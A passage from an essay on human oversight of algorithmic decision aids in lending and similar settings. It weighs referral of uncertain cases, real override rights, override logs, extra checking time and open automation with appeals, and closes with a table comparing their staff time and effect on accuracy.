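The case for showing only evidence is weaker than this may suggest. The group with evidence alone and the group with a bare recommendation differ by only 0.10, which could be due to chance given the standard errors of 0.06. A lower threshold is also not necessarily worse. The second analyst catches five more frauds, and whether that justifies accusing five more honest customers is a value judgement. A bank that has made this judgement deliberately would not want its software to change it unnoticed.

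A third possibility is for the system to refer uncertain cases to a person, as lenders do when a yellow light sends an application to an analyst. Suppose an aid that decides all 240 applications is right in 90% of them, or 216. It now refers the 40 where its confidence is lowest, of which it would have got only 60% right, and is right in 96% of the other 200. An officer who spends ten minutes on each referred case needs 400 minutes, which fits into a working day. If she gets 80% of them right, the bank makes 192 + 32 = 224 right decisions, or 93%.

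The gain depends on whether the system declines the cases it is most likely to get wrong. If the 40 declined applications were no harder than the rest, the aid would have been right in 36 of them and the officer in 32, so the bank would end up with 212 right decisions. Declining cases would not have helped the nurse either if the model had refused people back from parental leave with high confidence.

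### Real power to override

The right to override a decision aid means little if overriding it takes more work than accepting its recommendation. Austria's employment service commissioned a system to help with job placement. Adensamer and colleagues report that employees have to give a reason only when they reject its suggestion. Explaining their objections leaves them less time for job seekers.

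An organisation could ask for the same short justification whether an officer follows the aid or overrides it. In the earlier calculation of unequal blame, this would lower how certain she needs to be before overriding from 92% to 83%. Equal blame for both kinds of mistake would lower it further, to 50%. Paperwork is the smaller part of the problem in that example, so a bank that simplifies its override form but still punishes only failed overrides will not change much.

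People seem to value even a little influence over an algorithm's decisions. Adensamer and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people were less averse to an algorithm if they could adjust its decisions slightly. This is evidence about acceptance, and the ability to make small adjustments may lead employees to accept a system without giving them much real authority.

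Not all overrides deserve protection. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than an algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges with aggravating conditions. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did little to predict misconduct. Both groups used information the algorithm had not considered, but only the first group chose the right information.

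A log of overrides can help an employer tell such people apart if it records the reason as well as the decision. For loans, the log would be more complete if the bank also approved a small random selection of the applicants the aid rejects. Loans to applicants like the one with the leaking roof lose 200 each on average, so a test with 100 of them would cost about 20,000. Wrong refusals would then show up in the records, and officers would run some risk by following a wrong "Reject".

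How managers use the log matters as much as what it contains. If they set a target like the one reported at UnitedHealth, the log would become a way to discourage overrides. An employer that wants employees to object to wrong recommendations should use the log to evaluate the aid, and judge an employee's overrides only by their results.

Employees also need time that managers can't fill with more files. The evidence for this is indirect. Adensamer and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found that lowering people's mental load can reduce automation bias.

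A rough calculation suggests that giving officers more time to check can save more than it costs. One officer with 240 applications a day can check 26 of them, while two officers with 120 each can check 80 between them. If 24 of the aid's 240 recommendations are wrong, one officer's checked files contain an average of 2.6 errors and two officers' contain 8. If the second officer costs 300 a day, the bank pays about 56 for each of the 5.4 additional errors in the checked files. Many errors leave no trace in the file, but even if the officers could recognise only one in ten, each one recognised would cost about 560. The bank loses more than that, 1,000, on each good customer it refuses. The calculation assumes that officers do not turn right recommendations into wrong decisions while checking.

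Finally, each system needs a named owner who answers for its results across all cases. The owner must be able to stop the system, see its logs and order tests. An owner would have given the loan officer somebody to report to, though no more control over the nurse's application.

### Letting the system decide openly

The opposite approach is to stop asking employees to approve recommendations. The organisation lets the system make the decisions and discloses this. Management is responsible for the whole system, including its threshold, its error rates for different groups of customers and the handling of complaints. This fits the principle that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority to decide, because managers, unlike employees, can change or stop the system.

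The argument for it is strongest where the system alone is more accurate than people, because human involvement then tends to make results worse, as in the 2024 meta-analysis and the study of hiring tests. An officer who signs 240 recommendations a day adds almost no accuracy, but her signature makes it look as if someone has considered each case.

Openness would also make it easier for employees to be honest with customers. A consultant who is allowed to say that the software refused the loan, and who can name the person to appeal to, has less reason to invent a story about the currency market.

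The bank would still need people to handle appeals. If the system refuses 60 of 240 applicants and a tenth of them appeal, six appeals at half an hour each take three hours. But most people do not appeal, so appeals are a poor way to find errors, and the bank would also have to review a random sample of decisions. Reviewing 24 a day at ten minutes each would take another four hours. Over a year, the sample would cover more than 5,000 cases, enough to notice a pattern like the one that affected the nurse.

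Open automation works badly where employees have information that the system lacks, as the child-welfare workers did when they overrode miscalculated scores. It also removes the everyday practice that future reviewers of appeals would need. The law also limits it, more strictly in the EU than in the UK.

The largest uncertainty is whether managers would accept the responsibility. The studies that favour automation compare accuracy, and none examined what managers do after a system they are responsible for has harmed a customer. A head of lending can blame the vendor as easily as a loan officer can blame the software. A written commitment would help if it named the manager responsible, the error rates at which she would halt the system, and who checks those rates.

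### What the remedies cost

The hours below give a rough comparison for the loan office. They again assume that signing off a recommendation takes one minute and a real check takes ten. They also assume that reading an explanation adds half a minute per file.

| Remedy | Staff time for 240 applications | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping duties | 4 hours, plus meetings before the introduction | Untested |
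| Telling employees they are responsible | 4 hours | None found in personnel selection, fewer errors in one flight simulation, none found among pilots |
| Explanations | 6 hours | Helpful if checking is easier than doing the task, otherwise doubtful |
| Judging before seeing the recommendation | About 44 hours | Less automation bias in some experiments, no improvement in psychiatric risk decisions |
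| Evidence without a verdict | 68% longer per decision than with a recommendation in the word puzzles | No significant difference |
| Declining 40 uncertain cases | Just under 7 hours | From 90% to 93% if the system recognises the hard cases, down to 88% if it does not |
| Override rights with protected time | 16 hours (two officers) | Depends on what the employees know |
| Open automation with appeals and samples | 7 hours | Better where the system alone beats people, worse where employees have extra information |

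It would take too long for loan officers to assess every small loan before seeing the AI's recommendation, but a bank could require this for a random tenth of the files. This would take about four extra hours a day and show whether the officers' own judgement adds anything.

A bank that has to choose between stronger override rights and open automation could try both. For some months, it could randomly assign each application either to an officer with enough time to examine it or to the system alone, with a right of appeal and a named owner in both cases. It would then compare repayments, complaints and refusal rates for different groups of customers. In the EU, it would first have to check that the law allows the system to decide alone. If the officers had spent the previous five years signing one file a minute, the bank would also have to train them before the trial to make the comparison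 fair.
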